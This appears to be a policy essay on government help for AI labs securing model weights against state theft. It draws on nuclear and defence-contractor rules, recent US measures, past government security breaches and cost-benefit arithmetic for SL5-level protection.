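Private companies own most American nuclear plants. Their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers that the plants must be able to defeat. It includes a well-armed team willing to die, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The exact numbers and weapons are secret. The commission tests the plants' defences with mock assaults at least once every three years.

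Section 50.13 of the federal rules on nuclear energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, limits the duty by exempting applicants for a reactor licence from designing the plant to withstand attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal rules, dates this text to September 1967. A Florida resident had argued that reactors planned near Miami should be able to survive an attack from Cuba. The regulator of the time thought that protecting the country from foreign enemies was the armed forces' job, and a federal court upheld its position in 1968. CustomsMobile's *Attacks and destructive acts* shows that the exemption also appears in a newer set of reactor rules.

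People who favour partnership could fairly cite this as a precedent, since the US government accepted long ago that the private owner of a dangerous facility does not have to match a hostile state alone. But section 50.13 sets an owner's obligations and doesn't address what an owner could do. It also gives the plant no extra help, because the regulator assumed that the armed forces were already there.

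The comparison with AI labs is sound in some ways. In both industries, owners would bear only part of the harm from a successful attack, insiders are a serious danger, and the operator knows the site better than any agency does. Anthropic currently decides for itself which attackers are "out of scope." Under a design basis threat for labs, a regulator would make that decision, and it could set one list of attackers for every lab and test each lab against it.

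The comparison with reactors doesn't hold when the attacker is a state. A missile strike on a reactor would be obvious and probably an act of war, so fear of retaliation helps prevent it. But a state might steal model weights without anybody noticing, and a government can't retaliate for a theft it doesn't know about. Governments also spy on one another constantly and rarely treat it as war.

Theft of model weights is harder to detect and reverse than theft of nuclear material. If a thief takes nuclear material, less remains, so careful accounting can reveal the loss and police may get the material back. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, and a lab that finds one copy still doesn't know how many others exist.

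An exemption based on who the attacker is would also be hard to apply to a computer network, because a lab that finds an intruder may not know for months whether it is a criminal group or a state. A rule for labs would work better if it specified the attacker's resources, as RAND's categories do. If a government copied section 50.13, it would excuse labs from preparing for the attackers at issue here, even though no army would be defending the weights against them.

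A later nuclear rule is more promising. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009) requires applicants for new reactors to assess what would happen if a large commercial aircraft hit the plant. They must show, among other things, that either the core would stay cool or the containment building would remain intact. The owner has to limit the damage but does not have to stop the aircraft. A lab could similarly make stolen weights less valuable by encrypting them so that they work only on its own hardware. Nevo wants the government to help fund hardware that would make this more practical.

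### What defence contractors have to do

Defence contractors already combine private ownership with close government supervision. To hold classified material, a company needs a facility clearance, and a government agency or cleared contractor must sponsor it for work that requires access. The company must then get its senior managers cleared, appoint a security officer, run an insider-threat programme, report suspicious contacts and admit government inspectors. If foreign owners could influence the company, it must also agree to measures that limit their influence.

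In return, cleared contractors get something close to all six inputs. Their staff have government clearances, and the companies can receive classified warnings. The arrangement also shows that a government can impose demanding rules on a company without owning it.

But these rules cover only classified information. A lab that builds a secret model for the military has to protect that model under the rules, but they don't apply to its commercial weights. Arnold's proposal to make the most dangerous models state secrets would bring those models under the rules. US officials can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so this would probably need a new law or a contract that gave the government such control. The protection would still be imperfect, since the F-35 designs that Ladish mentioned were stolen from defence contractors.

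### What has the United States done since 2024?

In October 2024, President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI that made it government policy to protect the American AI industry from foreign intelligence threats. He told officials to review whether the intelligence agencies were giving those threats enough priority. He also asked the agencies to list weak points in the AI supply chain and the ways foreign actors might exploit them, but the memorandum placed no new duties on labs.

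The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (*President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*). It recommends that defence, homeland-security and intelligence agencies work with leading AI developers to protect their innovations from hackers and insiders. It also includes new technical standards for high-security data centres, but those are for military and intelligence use. These are recommendations to agencies and give labs no enforceable right to help.

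Congress went a little further in the defence authorization act for 2026. It told the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it buys, covering risks such as insiders, compromised suppliers and theft, and to apply them through its contracts. Those standards can bind only labs that want the Pentagon's business.

A separate proposal, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would require the NSA to write a "playbook" for defending advanced AI from theft by foreign states. House members from both parties introduced the bill in June 2025. The NSA would have to consult developers and identify any level of security that would require substantial government involvement. The middle form depends on nearly the same question, and a careful public answer would be more useful than most of what officials have said so far. The bill would not require the labs to follow the NSA's advice.

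In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Its stated aims include protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but its detailed instructions are mostly about other matters. It required agencies to set up a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with industry, to find software flaws and coordinate fixes, and to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director uses the test results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

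The clearinghouse could help a lab as it helps any company with vulnerable software. Early access mainly helps the government, and if it involved putting the weights on government computers, it would give attackers another place to steal them from. The order requires suitable protection against hackers and insiders during early access but doesn't specify what form the access takes. It also rules out using the programme to create a licensing requirement. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that such voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice and that firms that stay out may face informal pressure.

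Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August 2026 deadline, but the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). A SiliconANGLE headline the same day read *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described continuing talks on secret safety measures and reported that lawmakers had criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Later that month, the NSA's deputy director would not name the companies taking part in the testing programme, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The framework was still secret in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models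 remains hidden*.

Secrecy makes sense for the details of a hacking test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the framework includes any help with protecting weights. The published order suggests that the framework is meant to find out what a model can do rather than to protect it from spies.

On 29 September, the heads of several companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord with Trump. They agreed to internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside audits and oversight by independent board members, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The controls include stopping models from breaking into other systems, but Mascellino mentions nothing specific about keeping spies out of the labs. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

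The NSA's statement of 8 December 2026 is the most direct public sign that an intelligence agency is helping the labs defend themselves. It followed reports that the agency was considering limits on AI research into cryptography, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The statement doesn't oblige the NSA to keep helping or the labs to cooperate.

| Measure | Who has to act | What a lab has to do |
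|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | Intelligence and other agencies | Nothing |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Nobody: it recommends actions to agencies | Nothing |
| Defence authorization act for 2026 | The Pentagon | Meet the standards if its Pentagon contracts include them |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, as introduced | The NSA | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Several agencies, including the NSA | Nothing, though it may offer its models for testing |
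| White House accord, September 2026 | The companies that signed, by promise only | Keep the promise; no regulator enforces it |
| NSA statement, December 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

In two years, the US government has established plenty of contact with the labs but has imposed hardly any enforceable duty on them to secure their model weights. Some help may be secret, so the public record probably understates what agencies do, but secrecy can't explain the lack of a public minimum standard.

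The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, also relies heavily on advice. The National Protective Security Authority, which is part of the domestic intelligence service MI5, and the National Cyber Security Centre publish guidance for technology companies on topics such as foreign investors and approaches from fake recruiters. Anyone can read it without a clearance, and companies are free to ignore it. The National Security Act 2023 strengthened the government's legal powers, and a person who steals trade secrets for a foreign power can now face up to 14 years in prison, but the Act places no duty on the lab.

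### What do RAND and Nevo propose?

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how seven US regimes enforce security rules in other industries. It also sets out four possible arrangements for AI and rates each one.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood that labs comply | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards that the government enforces on every high-risk developer | High | High | High |
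| Security conditions for selling AI to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low | Low |

Under the first option, Congress would pass a law and create a new institute in the Department of Commerce. Developers would submit security plans, undergo inspections and report incidents. Government teams would test their defences, and the regulator could suspend a developer's operations. RAND thought this option had the greatest potential to protect against states. The second option resembles what Congress has told the Pentagon to do, but a lab can avoid the rules by not selling to the government.

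Mitch and colleagues do not choose among the four arrangements. They think strict government rules may be justified if AI could cause catastrophic harm, and lighter arrangements may be enough if the danger is smaller. Their ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried these arrangements on AI labs.

The fourth option, which RAND rated lowest for security, consists mainly of intelligence-sharing, government attack tests and access to official vetting. Its low rating suggests that help from agencies may not be enough to make labs safe. The rating is for the industry as a whole, where some companies would decline the help or fail to act on it. A single lab that accepted everything and followed the advice could do much better, but a thief can choose the weakest lab with a good enough model. The power to bind every competitor at once, which no company can buy either, may therefore be worth more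 than any of the six inputs.

Nevo's "sprint" would expand government help over two or three years. White House officials would coordinate many agencies. The NSA would share its techniques for inspecting software with the labs. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs and to prove that software follows its rules. The Department of Commerce would trace AI hardware from the factory to the data centre, including shipping routes where somebody could tamper with it. The government might then draw up a list of trusted suppliers and keep a reserve of critical parts.

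For buildings, Nevo wants to start with a feasibility study and small pilot sites, and build full-scale facilities later. The pilot sites would run finished models but not train large new ones. They could also house a model in an emergency, if a lab discovered after training that it was too dangerous to keep in an ordinary data centre.

His aim is "optionality", meaning that the country should have the tools ready and decide later whether to require them, pay for them or make them voluntary. That makes the plan easier to accept, because it need not slow any lab down at first. But when a crisis comes, the tools may exist without any lab having installed them. Retrofitting a working company could take years, even if the equipment has already been designed.

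Nevo's plan and RAND's study are not independent, because Nevo led RAND's 2024 report, and Mitch and colleagues thank him for strategic guidance on theirs. Trump's June 2026 order overlaps with Nevo's plan on software flaws, but it does not provide for attack exercises against the labs, staff screening or secure facilities for commercial models.

One item on Nevo's list, the US government's technology for preventing hardware tampering, fits the middle form particularly well. He notes that the government has sometimes refused to share this technology, and he asks it to license or release what it can. The technology might help someone build the tamperproof devices that SL5 requires for a protected model to serve customers, but a lab can't buy it until officials agree to license or release it. Only people with access to the technology can judge whether it would work on AI chips.

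## Are governments able to protect secrets of this kind themselves?

A lab that accepts help from intelligence agencies has to trust their security as well as its own, and their record is a reason to hesitate. Spies gave the Soviet Union the design of the first plutonium bomb before the Americans had tested it. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had copied its files on millions of people, including people it had investigated for security clearances. Outsiders began publishing the NSA's hacking tools in 2016 and the CIA's in 2017.

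Most of the owners of these secrets already had what the labs are asking for, including cleared staff, guarded sites and intelligence on foreign spies. Hacking tools are also much like model weights, because a foreign state can copy the files and use them. Nevo wants the NSA and the CIA to help lead attack exercises against the labs, but both agencies have lost the kind of tools they would bring. A sceptic may fairly doubt that agencies that failed to protect their own files can protect those of others.

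Supporters of partnership sometimes cite similar evidence for the opposite conclusion. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* lists Chinese breaches of Microsoft, phone companies and the State Department as signs that hackers could steal AI models. They are, but the State Department breach also shows that hackers have broken into the government that would be helping the labs.

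### How did the secrets get out?

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project on closed sites, censored letters, and divided the work so that most people knew only their own part. But Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944 and by June 1945 had given a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. British officials had vouched for him, and the Americans took their word for it. Theodore Hall, a teenage American physicist, passed on secrets independently, so the Soviets could compare the two accounts.

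The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb in August 1949. It took four years largely because it had to make its own plutonium, and there is no public evidence that anyone stole a bomb's worth from the Americans. The Manhattan Project therefore protected its material much better than its knowledge. A stolen training method is like Fuchs's description, since the thief still needs computers and engineers to use it, while stolen weights are closer to a finished bomb.

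The CIA's loss is a better comparison for weights. The agency's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that in spring 2016 an employee copied between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes from the network where the CIA developed its hacking tools. The network was accredited and met all the agency's requirements, but users shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on removable drives, and nobody monitored what people did. The CIA learned of the theft a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools. If the thief had given them to a foreign state instead, the investigators wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

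The investigators could not say how much the employee took, and their upper estimate was almost 200 times the lower one. At RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month, removing the lower amount would have taken nearly four months, and the upper amount more than 56 years. The CIA's network was well below the standard RAND sets for labs, so the theft is poor evidence that such a standard would fail. The investigators also thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools. That folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy, which supports RAND's view that large files are easier to guard.

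The investigators blamed a culture that had "prioritized building cyber weapons at the expense of securing their own systems". Labs are also tempted to put building ahead of security, and state ownership evidently does not remove that temptation. The threat of prison did not stop the thief either, and a judge sentenced him to 40 years for espionage and other crimes (Department of Justice, *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Shulte Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison*).

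The NSA's loss is harder to learn from, because the public still doesn't know how it happened. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools in August 2016. They included a Windows exploit that other attackers used the next year in WannaCry, malware that disrupted British hospitals. The FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home a huge number of secret files, but prosecutors never accused him of supplying the group. The leak might have come from an insider, a careless employee or an outside hacker.

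The personnel files were stolen from the unclassified network of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Hackers got in with a contractor's stolen login details. They took data on more than 21.5 million people, including employees' families and friends, according to EPIC's *House Report Criticizes OPM Handling of Massive Data Breach Last Year* (2016). Krebs on Security (2016) reports that the data included background investigations and fingerprints.

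*The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a staff report for the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority, blamed the leaders of the Office of Personnel Management for the theft. Republicans had a reason to be harsh about an agency under a Democratic president, but the agency's own inspector general had been warning about its security for years. The theft shows what can happen when an ordinary office neglects basic precautions, but it is little evidence of what the government can do when it tries hard.

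A similar loss in February 2026 is more relevant to government help for labs. The FBI found intruders in an unclassified system that stored data from its surveillance. They had got in through a third party. *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (2026) describes suspicions of Chinese involvement that its publisher, Nextgov/FCW, could not confirm. A foreign service with the targets' phone numbers could work out which of its agents the FBI was watching and tell them to lie low. If one of those agents worked at a lab, the FBI's investigation would have become less useful to that lab.

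Contractors can lose government secrets too. In February 2026, a judge sentenced Peter Williams to 87 months in prison for stealing eight components of hacking tools over three years from his employer, a US defence contractor that sold such software only to the US government and selected allies. Williams sold the components to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Lawfare reports that he had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency and rose to run the contractor's hacking-tools subsidiary. Labs that recruit from intelligence agencies should not assume that this background makes someone trustworthy.

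### What does Salt Typhoon count for?

The Salt Typhoon hackers, whom US investigators link to the Chinese state, mostly attacked private companies, so their success partly supports the claim that companies need help. In *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, Gallagher (2026) reports that they breached at least nine major American phone and internet providers and targeted the phones of leading politicians.

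But the government had contributed to the problem. The hackers reached the systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, which US law had required the companies to make possible. A 2022 report commissioned by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the networks, and the agency kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden, who had pressed for its release, thinks earlier publication would have given Congress time to require better security and prevent the hacks. That is uncertain, because former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the weaknesses in the report for early reconnaissance but did not get in that way.

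T-Mobile did much better than the other companies. Its security staff spent months looking for suspicious activity and found the intruders early. Its security chief and three colleagues then cut the cable of a compromised machine in a data centre, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). A private company can evidently beat some state hackers, but these hackers were targeting hundreds of companies, so they probably did not mount an OC5 operation against T-Mobile.

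The cases therefore count against different arrangements.

| Kind of loss | Cases | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Government insider | Manhattan Project, CIA tools | Trusting state-run sites and state vetting to stop insiders |
| Unclassified government system | OPM files, FBI surveillance data | Giving agencies sensitive records about labs and their staff |
| Contractor | Williams's sale of hacking tools | Assuming that a private firm is safe because it works closely with government |
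| Private operator | Salt Typhoon | Leaving security to companies without enforceable standards |
| Unknown | NSA tools | Assuming that an agency can keep its own attack tools secret |

### Did an AI model break into the NSA's classified systems?

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI and the economy that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Warner was arguing for mandatory tests of advanced models before release, so a dramatic example helped his case.

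The incident was a test of the government's own defences. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an unnamed US official gave a milder account, confirming that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities within hours but saying this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA declined to comment. Finding a vulnerability takes less work than exploiting it and extracting data. Classified networks are also separate from the internet, and the testers may well have started with access that a foreign attacker would first have to gain.

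Shashank Joshi of the Economist, whose article spread Warner's remark, later wrote that taking the remark literally would be a mistake. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, he thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under particular conditions. IANS Research's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it.

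More than 100 security experts and company leaders also played down the danger from Mythos, in a letter asking the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's newest models. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of them use such models in their work, so they had an interest in the outcome. If other models are about as good, more attackers can find the same flaws, which should give the NSA little reassurance.

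Even on the milder account, the government's most sensitive networks had flaws that its own experts had not fixed. In November, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said of government and private institutions, "They know that their legacy systems have vulnerabilities." He was explaining a series of outages, including one on the NSA's classified network. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reports that the agency blamed routine maintenance, so that outage doesn't count as a breach.

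The Mythos test does not show that the labs' networks are any more secure, because nobody has published the results of the same test on a lab. Mythos might find just as many flaws there. Anthropic also helped the government by supplying the model, since the agencies learned what to repair.

### How much can a list of failures prove?

Like RAND's collection of successful attacks, these cases cannot show how often defences fail. Agencies do not announce the secrets they have kept, so nobody outside government knows how many were guarded as closely as these. Five losses would be a tenth of the total if there were 50 such secrets, but only one in a thousand if there were 5,000.

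Governments also do not announce the thefts they have missed. Britain hid its wartime success in breaking German codes from the public until 1974, but John Cairncross, a Soviet spy at the code-breaking centre, passed decoded messages to Moscow during the war. The public record omits both missed thefts and unannounced successes, so we cannot tell from it whether governments are better or worse at protecting secrets than they appear.

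How secrets were lost is more informative than the number of cases. In the remote break-ins whose route is public, outsiders entered unclassified or commercial systems. Losses from secret sites mostly involved people who already had access. We would expect this pattern if isolation works fairly well against hackers and leaves insiders as the main danger. It suggests that a classified network would protect model weights better than an ordinary commercial one.

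Isolation can fail, though. In 2008, an infected flash drive carried spyware onto the US military's classified network. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed the breach two years later and blamed a foreign intelligence agency. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a three-year Chinese operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. Its sources said the operation had affected facilities of the Energy Department, whose national laboratories are Nevo's model for secure AI data centres. Those facilities may not have lost anything classified, but the report is a reason to ask how well the laboratories have protected their secrets before copying them.

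Secret networks are also safer partly because of the restrictions on their users. A lab could adopt many of these restrictions without joining the government, and a government project would lose much of the benefit if it relaxed them to speed up research. The CIA's developers had their own network partly because they wanted to work faster.

### Helping a lab without holding its weights

The damage from an agency's poor security depends on what the agency has to hold to help a lab. For example, it can warn a lab about a spy without having a copy of the lab's model weights. Hackers who later break into the agency may learn about the warning, but they cannot steal the weights from it.

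| Kind of help | What the agency may hold | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Its sources and the names of its contacts at the lab | Learn that a plan has leaked, and change it |
| Vetting | Private details of the lab's staff | Choose whom to bribe or blackmail |
| Attack exercises | A description of the lab's weaknesses | Use them before the lab fixes them |
| Testing or hosting models on government computers | A copy of the weights | Run the model |

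If a lab gives the government a copy of its model's weights and keeps its own, the risk of theft increases even if the government has better security. Suppose the lab has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a year, and a government agency has a 5 per cent chance of losing its copy. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5 per cent. The lab can avoid this added risk by letting government testers use the model on the lab's computers.

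The other kinds of help carry smaller risks, and an agency can reduce them. It could delete the report of an attack exercise once the lab has fixed the weaknesses. It could also tell the lab whether it has concerns about an applicant without keeping a list of everyone who has access to the weights.

### Would a shared facility or staff list be a richer target?

Putting several labs' models in one secure building would replace many targets with one. Suppose five labs each have an independent 10 per cent chance of having their weights stolen in a year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, while the chance that all five are stolen is one in 100,000. Now suppose all five models move to a shared facility that also has a 10 per cent chance of a breach in a year, and that a breach exposes everything. The chance of losing at least one model falls to 10 per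 cent, but the chance of losing all five rises to the same figure.

If the models are so similar that a thief needs only one, the shared facility looks much better, and it would stay better until its chance of a breach reached 41 per cent. But if each model would give the thief something new, the average number of stolen models also matters. That average is half a model a year under either arrangement, but the shared facility's average becomes higher if its risk of a breach rises above 10 per cent.

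Keeping every leading lab's models in one facility would probably raise the risk of attack, because the facility would be worth more to an attacker than any single lab. A top state might hesitate to use one of its few OC5 operations on a lab whose rivals have similar models, but it would have less reason to hesitate over a building that held them all. Separate vaults, with different keys and staff for each lab, would reduce the damage from a breach unless they shared a hidden flaw. But they would also reduce the savings in cost and expertise that make a shared building attractive.

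A shared list of cleared staff has a similar problem, though it contains no weights. Many lab employees already name their employer on public websites, so a spy doesn't need a government database to find them. A spy would value what investigators learn about their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of 'Cyber Hygiene' Led to OPM Hack* quotes the House report's warning that adversaries now had "intimate and embarrassing details" about people the country trusts with its secrets.

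Such a database can also expose people who are missing from it. The Washington Post reported in 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn officers from Beijing after the OPM theft, because China could compare the stolen files with the embassy's staff list and suspect anyone who had no file. A database of cleared lab staff could similarly help an attacker infer who works on a company's most secret projects. Keeping the detailed files apart from the lab's access lists would make both less useful to an attacker.

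### Which form of the claim does this damage?

These cases weaken the strong form of the argument most, because none of them shows that a state-run project leaks less than a private lab with the same government help. The CIA ran its own network with its own cleared staff and still had weaknesses that a lab's security team would recognize. A new state project might be far stricter, but its supporters would have to explain why it would not relax its rules under pressure to work faster.

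These failures weaken the middle form less. The cases of Fuchs and Williams show that officials can trust the wrong person, but a lab may still need government records to catch other spies. The failures do mean that a lab should expect less protection from accepting help, and that supporters of the middle form have to consider what each kind of help would expose. For example, if an agency lost its vetting files on lab staff, the loss could do more harm than the vetting had prevented.

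Poor government security hardly affects the weak form. An agency with bad security can still warn a lab that one of its suppliers works for a foreign state, and the lab can act on the warning without giving the agency anything worth stealing.

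## What would protection at this level cost, and who would pay?

Even with help from a government agency that leaked nothing, a lab would still have to do most of the work of protecting its weights. A lab that aimed for SL5 would have to pay for special buildings and hardware and accept slower research. It might also lose customers if its best models could no longer run on open networks, and staff if access required vetting or citizenship. Rough estimates exist only for the cost of the buildings.

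### Buildings and hardware

Nevo thinks building full-scale SL5 data centres would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. He gives no breakdown, but the figure seems to cover whole data centres, which the labs need anyway, so the extra cost of security is probably much smaller. Ladish guesses, even more roughly, that SL5 might take a third of an AI company's budget.

Tens of billions of dollars is a lot for a government programme but not for this industry. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb writes that a $30 billion financing package for a data centre would have been unprecedented five years ago and is now one of many. It also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of $5.3 trillion in capital spending from 2025 to 2030, and $30 billion is about 0.6 per cent of that. If money were the only obstacle, the industry could build a few secure data centres without a subsidy.

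The models that labs are protecting are also becoming more expensive to train. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of national AI capability, the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. RAND's budget ceiling for an OC5 operation is $1 billion, so a state may soon find it cheaper to steal a model than to train one.

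### Slower research

Delay may matter more to a company than expense. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues that labs resist strong security mainly because it slows them down. He thinks no company could accept measures that cut the speed of its research or product development by 50 per cent, a figure he gives as an example rather than an estimate. Nobody has measured how much SL5 would slow a frontier lab, because no lab has worked at that level.

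Rosen, the former White House official, said the labs needed three improvements. Each would cause delays. If a lab cuts its systems off from outside networks, researchers can't download a new tool when they want it. If it controls suppliers more tightly, somebody has to check each chip or program before anyone uses it. If it restricts what employees can reach, fewer people can spot a mistake or help with a problem.

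The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would go further. Machines that hold the most sensitive weights could run only code that the lab had tested and cryptographically signed. Each group of these machines would have to be in a single building, and large amounts of data would be moved between buildings on encrypted drives. The draft acknowledges that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Under RAND's version of SL5, staff could not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in a live product.

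RAND's experts disagreed about whether the number of people with access to the weights must, or even could, be cut to the low tens. The two sides may be closer than they sound, because a researcher can use a model without being able to read its weights. RAND recommends restricted interfaces for this and thinks they would greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. Brundage agrees that almost no uses of a model, even by a lab's own researchers, require direct access to the weights. But Thiergart and colleagues name important exceptions, including training, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model works internally). Some of that work is safety research, so a strict limit on access could also slow efforts to make the model safe.

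Research on data centre construction gives a rough idea of what delay costs. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models a 100-megawatt US data centre and finds that opening a year late would cost it more than $500 million over its lifetime. If the cost is proportional to the length of the delay and the size of the site, each month comes to about $40 million, or $400 million for a site ten times as large. But the estimate covers projects waiting for permits and electricity, while a lab with strict security could still use its computers. The estimate also leaves out the possibility that the lab might fall behind its competitors.

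A lab could postpone much of this cost by preparing for SL5 early. It would pay for buildings and hardware in advance, but its research would slow down only once it had a model that needed the protection. The SL5 task force wants labs to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows the companies' safety policies, also recommends this kind of preparation. Its impression from conversations with security specialists is that reaching SL5 from scratch in less than a couple of years would be prohibitively expensive.

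### Lost customers and lost staff

No lab is known to have withdrawn its main product to isolate the weights, so there is no figure for the sales a lab would lose by doing so.

A lab may not have long to earn money from a new model. In 2026, Anthropic re-released its Fable model to the public after a US government restriction. Francis (2026) notes that about a week later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored similarly on benchmarks and which anyone can download. Benchmarks don't capture everything customers want, but if a lab keeps a model offline for several months, its customers may be able to get something nearly as good for free.

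A lab that mainly uses its best model internally would lose less, because it could isolate that model and keep selling weaker ones. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of models' value to come from internal use as labs approach automated AI research.

A lab that vets its staff strictly could lose some of its best people. Brundage thinks requiring a security clearance for everyone at American frontier labs would be unworkable because so many important employees are not citizens, though he does not say how many. He also worries that annoyed researchers might join "a competitor down the street" or leave the country. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model, so losing them would be expensive.

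Cutting the number of people with access to the low tens would help with this problem, since the lab would need to vet only that small group strictly. Everyone else could work through the restricted interfaces without a clearance. This limit, which some of RAND's experts considered infeasible, might therefore let a lab keep its foreign researchers.

### When is strict security worth it to the lab?

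Suppose, for illustration, that a lab is six months ahead of a foreign rival. Strict security would slow its research by 10 per cent over the next 24 months, so it would lose 2.4 months of progress. The security would also cut the chance that the rival steals the weights and erases the lead from 60 per cent to 20 per cent. That reduction would preserve 2.4 months of the lead on average (0.4 × 6), so the lab would break even.

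The answer depends heavily on the slowdown, which is the number nobody has measured.

| Slowdown from strict security | Months lost over two years | Months saved on average | Net result for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 2.4 | gains 1.2 months |
| 10% | 2.4 | 2.4 | breaks even |
| 20% | 4.8 | 2.4 | loses 2.4 months |
| 50% | 12 | 2.4 | loses 9.6 months |

If strict security slowed the lab by 50 per cent, the lab would end up six months behind its rival even if nobody stole anything, but at 5 per cent it would have a selfish reason to adopt the measures. Experts who disagree about whether SL5 is worthwhile may be assuming different slowdowns.

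The sum counts the whole delay as a loss even if the theft happens anyway, but a delay can't shrink a lead that theft has already erased. If the lab cares only about its final lead, security at a 10 per cent slowdown is therefore slightly better than no security. The lab could expect a lead of 0.8 × 3.6, or about 2.9 months, with security, and 0.4 × 6, or 2.4 months, without it.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of the buildings and the loss of customers and staff, all of which weaken the case for security. The case is stronger if the rival could use the stolen model to speed up its own research and overtake the lab, which the calculation also ignores.

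But the largest omission is harm to the public. A thief who removed the model's safeguards could use it for cyberattacks or to help develop weapons. Most of the people harmed would have no connection to the lab, and their losses would not appear in its accounts.

### Why would a lab spend too little?

Suppose that people outside the lab would lose three times as much from the theft as the lab itself. Strict security is then worth 9.6 months to everyone together, but only 2.4 months to the lab. Society would accept a slowdown of up to 40 per cent, if we ignore what the public loses when useful AI arrives later, but the lab would refuse anything above 10 per cent. Even careful managers could make that choice, because the lab bears the whole delay and receives a quarter of the benefit.

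Competition makes the problem worse. A lab two months ahead of another American company would fall behind if it accepted a 2.4-month delay. The added security might also achieve little, because a foreign state that found the lab's weights too hard to steal could take the competitor's similar model instead. Even a lab willing to protect its weights at this level has reason to wait until its competitors do the same.

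The labs also can't easily solve this by promising one another to improve. AI Lab Watch points out that outsiders can't see how secure a company is and that a company can't readily prove it. Each lab will therefore reasonably suspect that the others are doing less than they promised.

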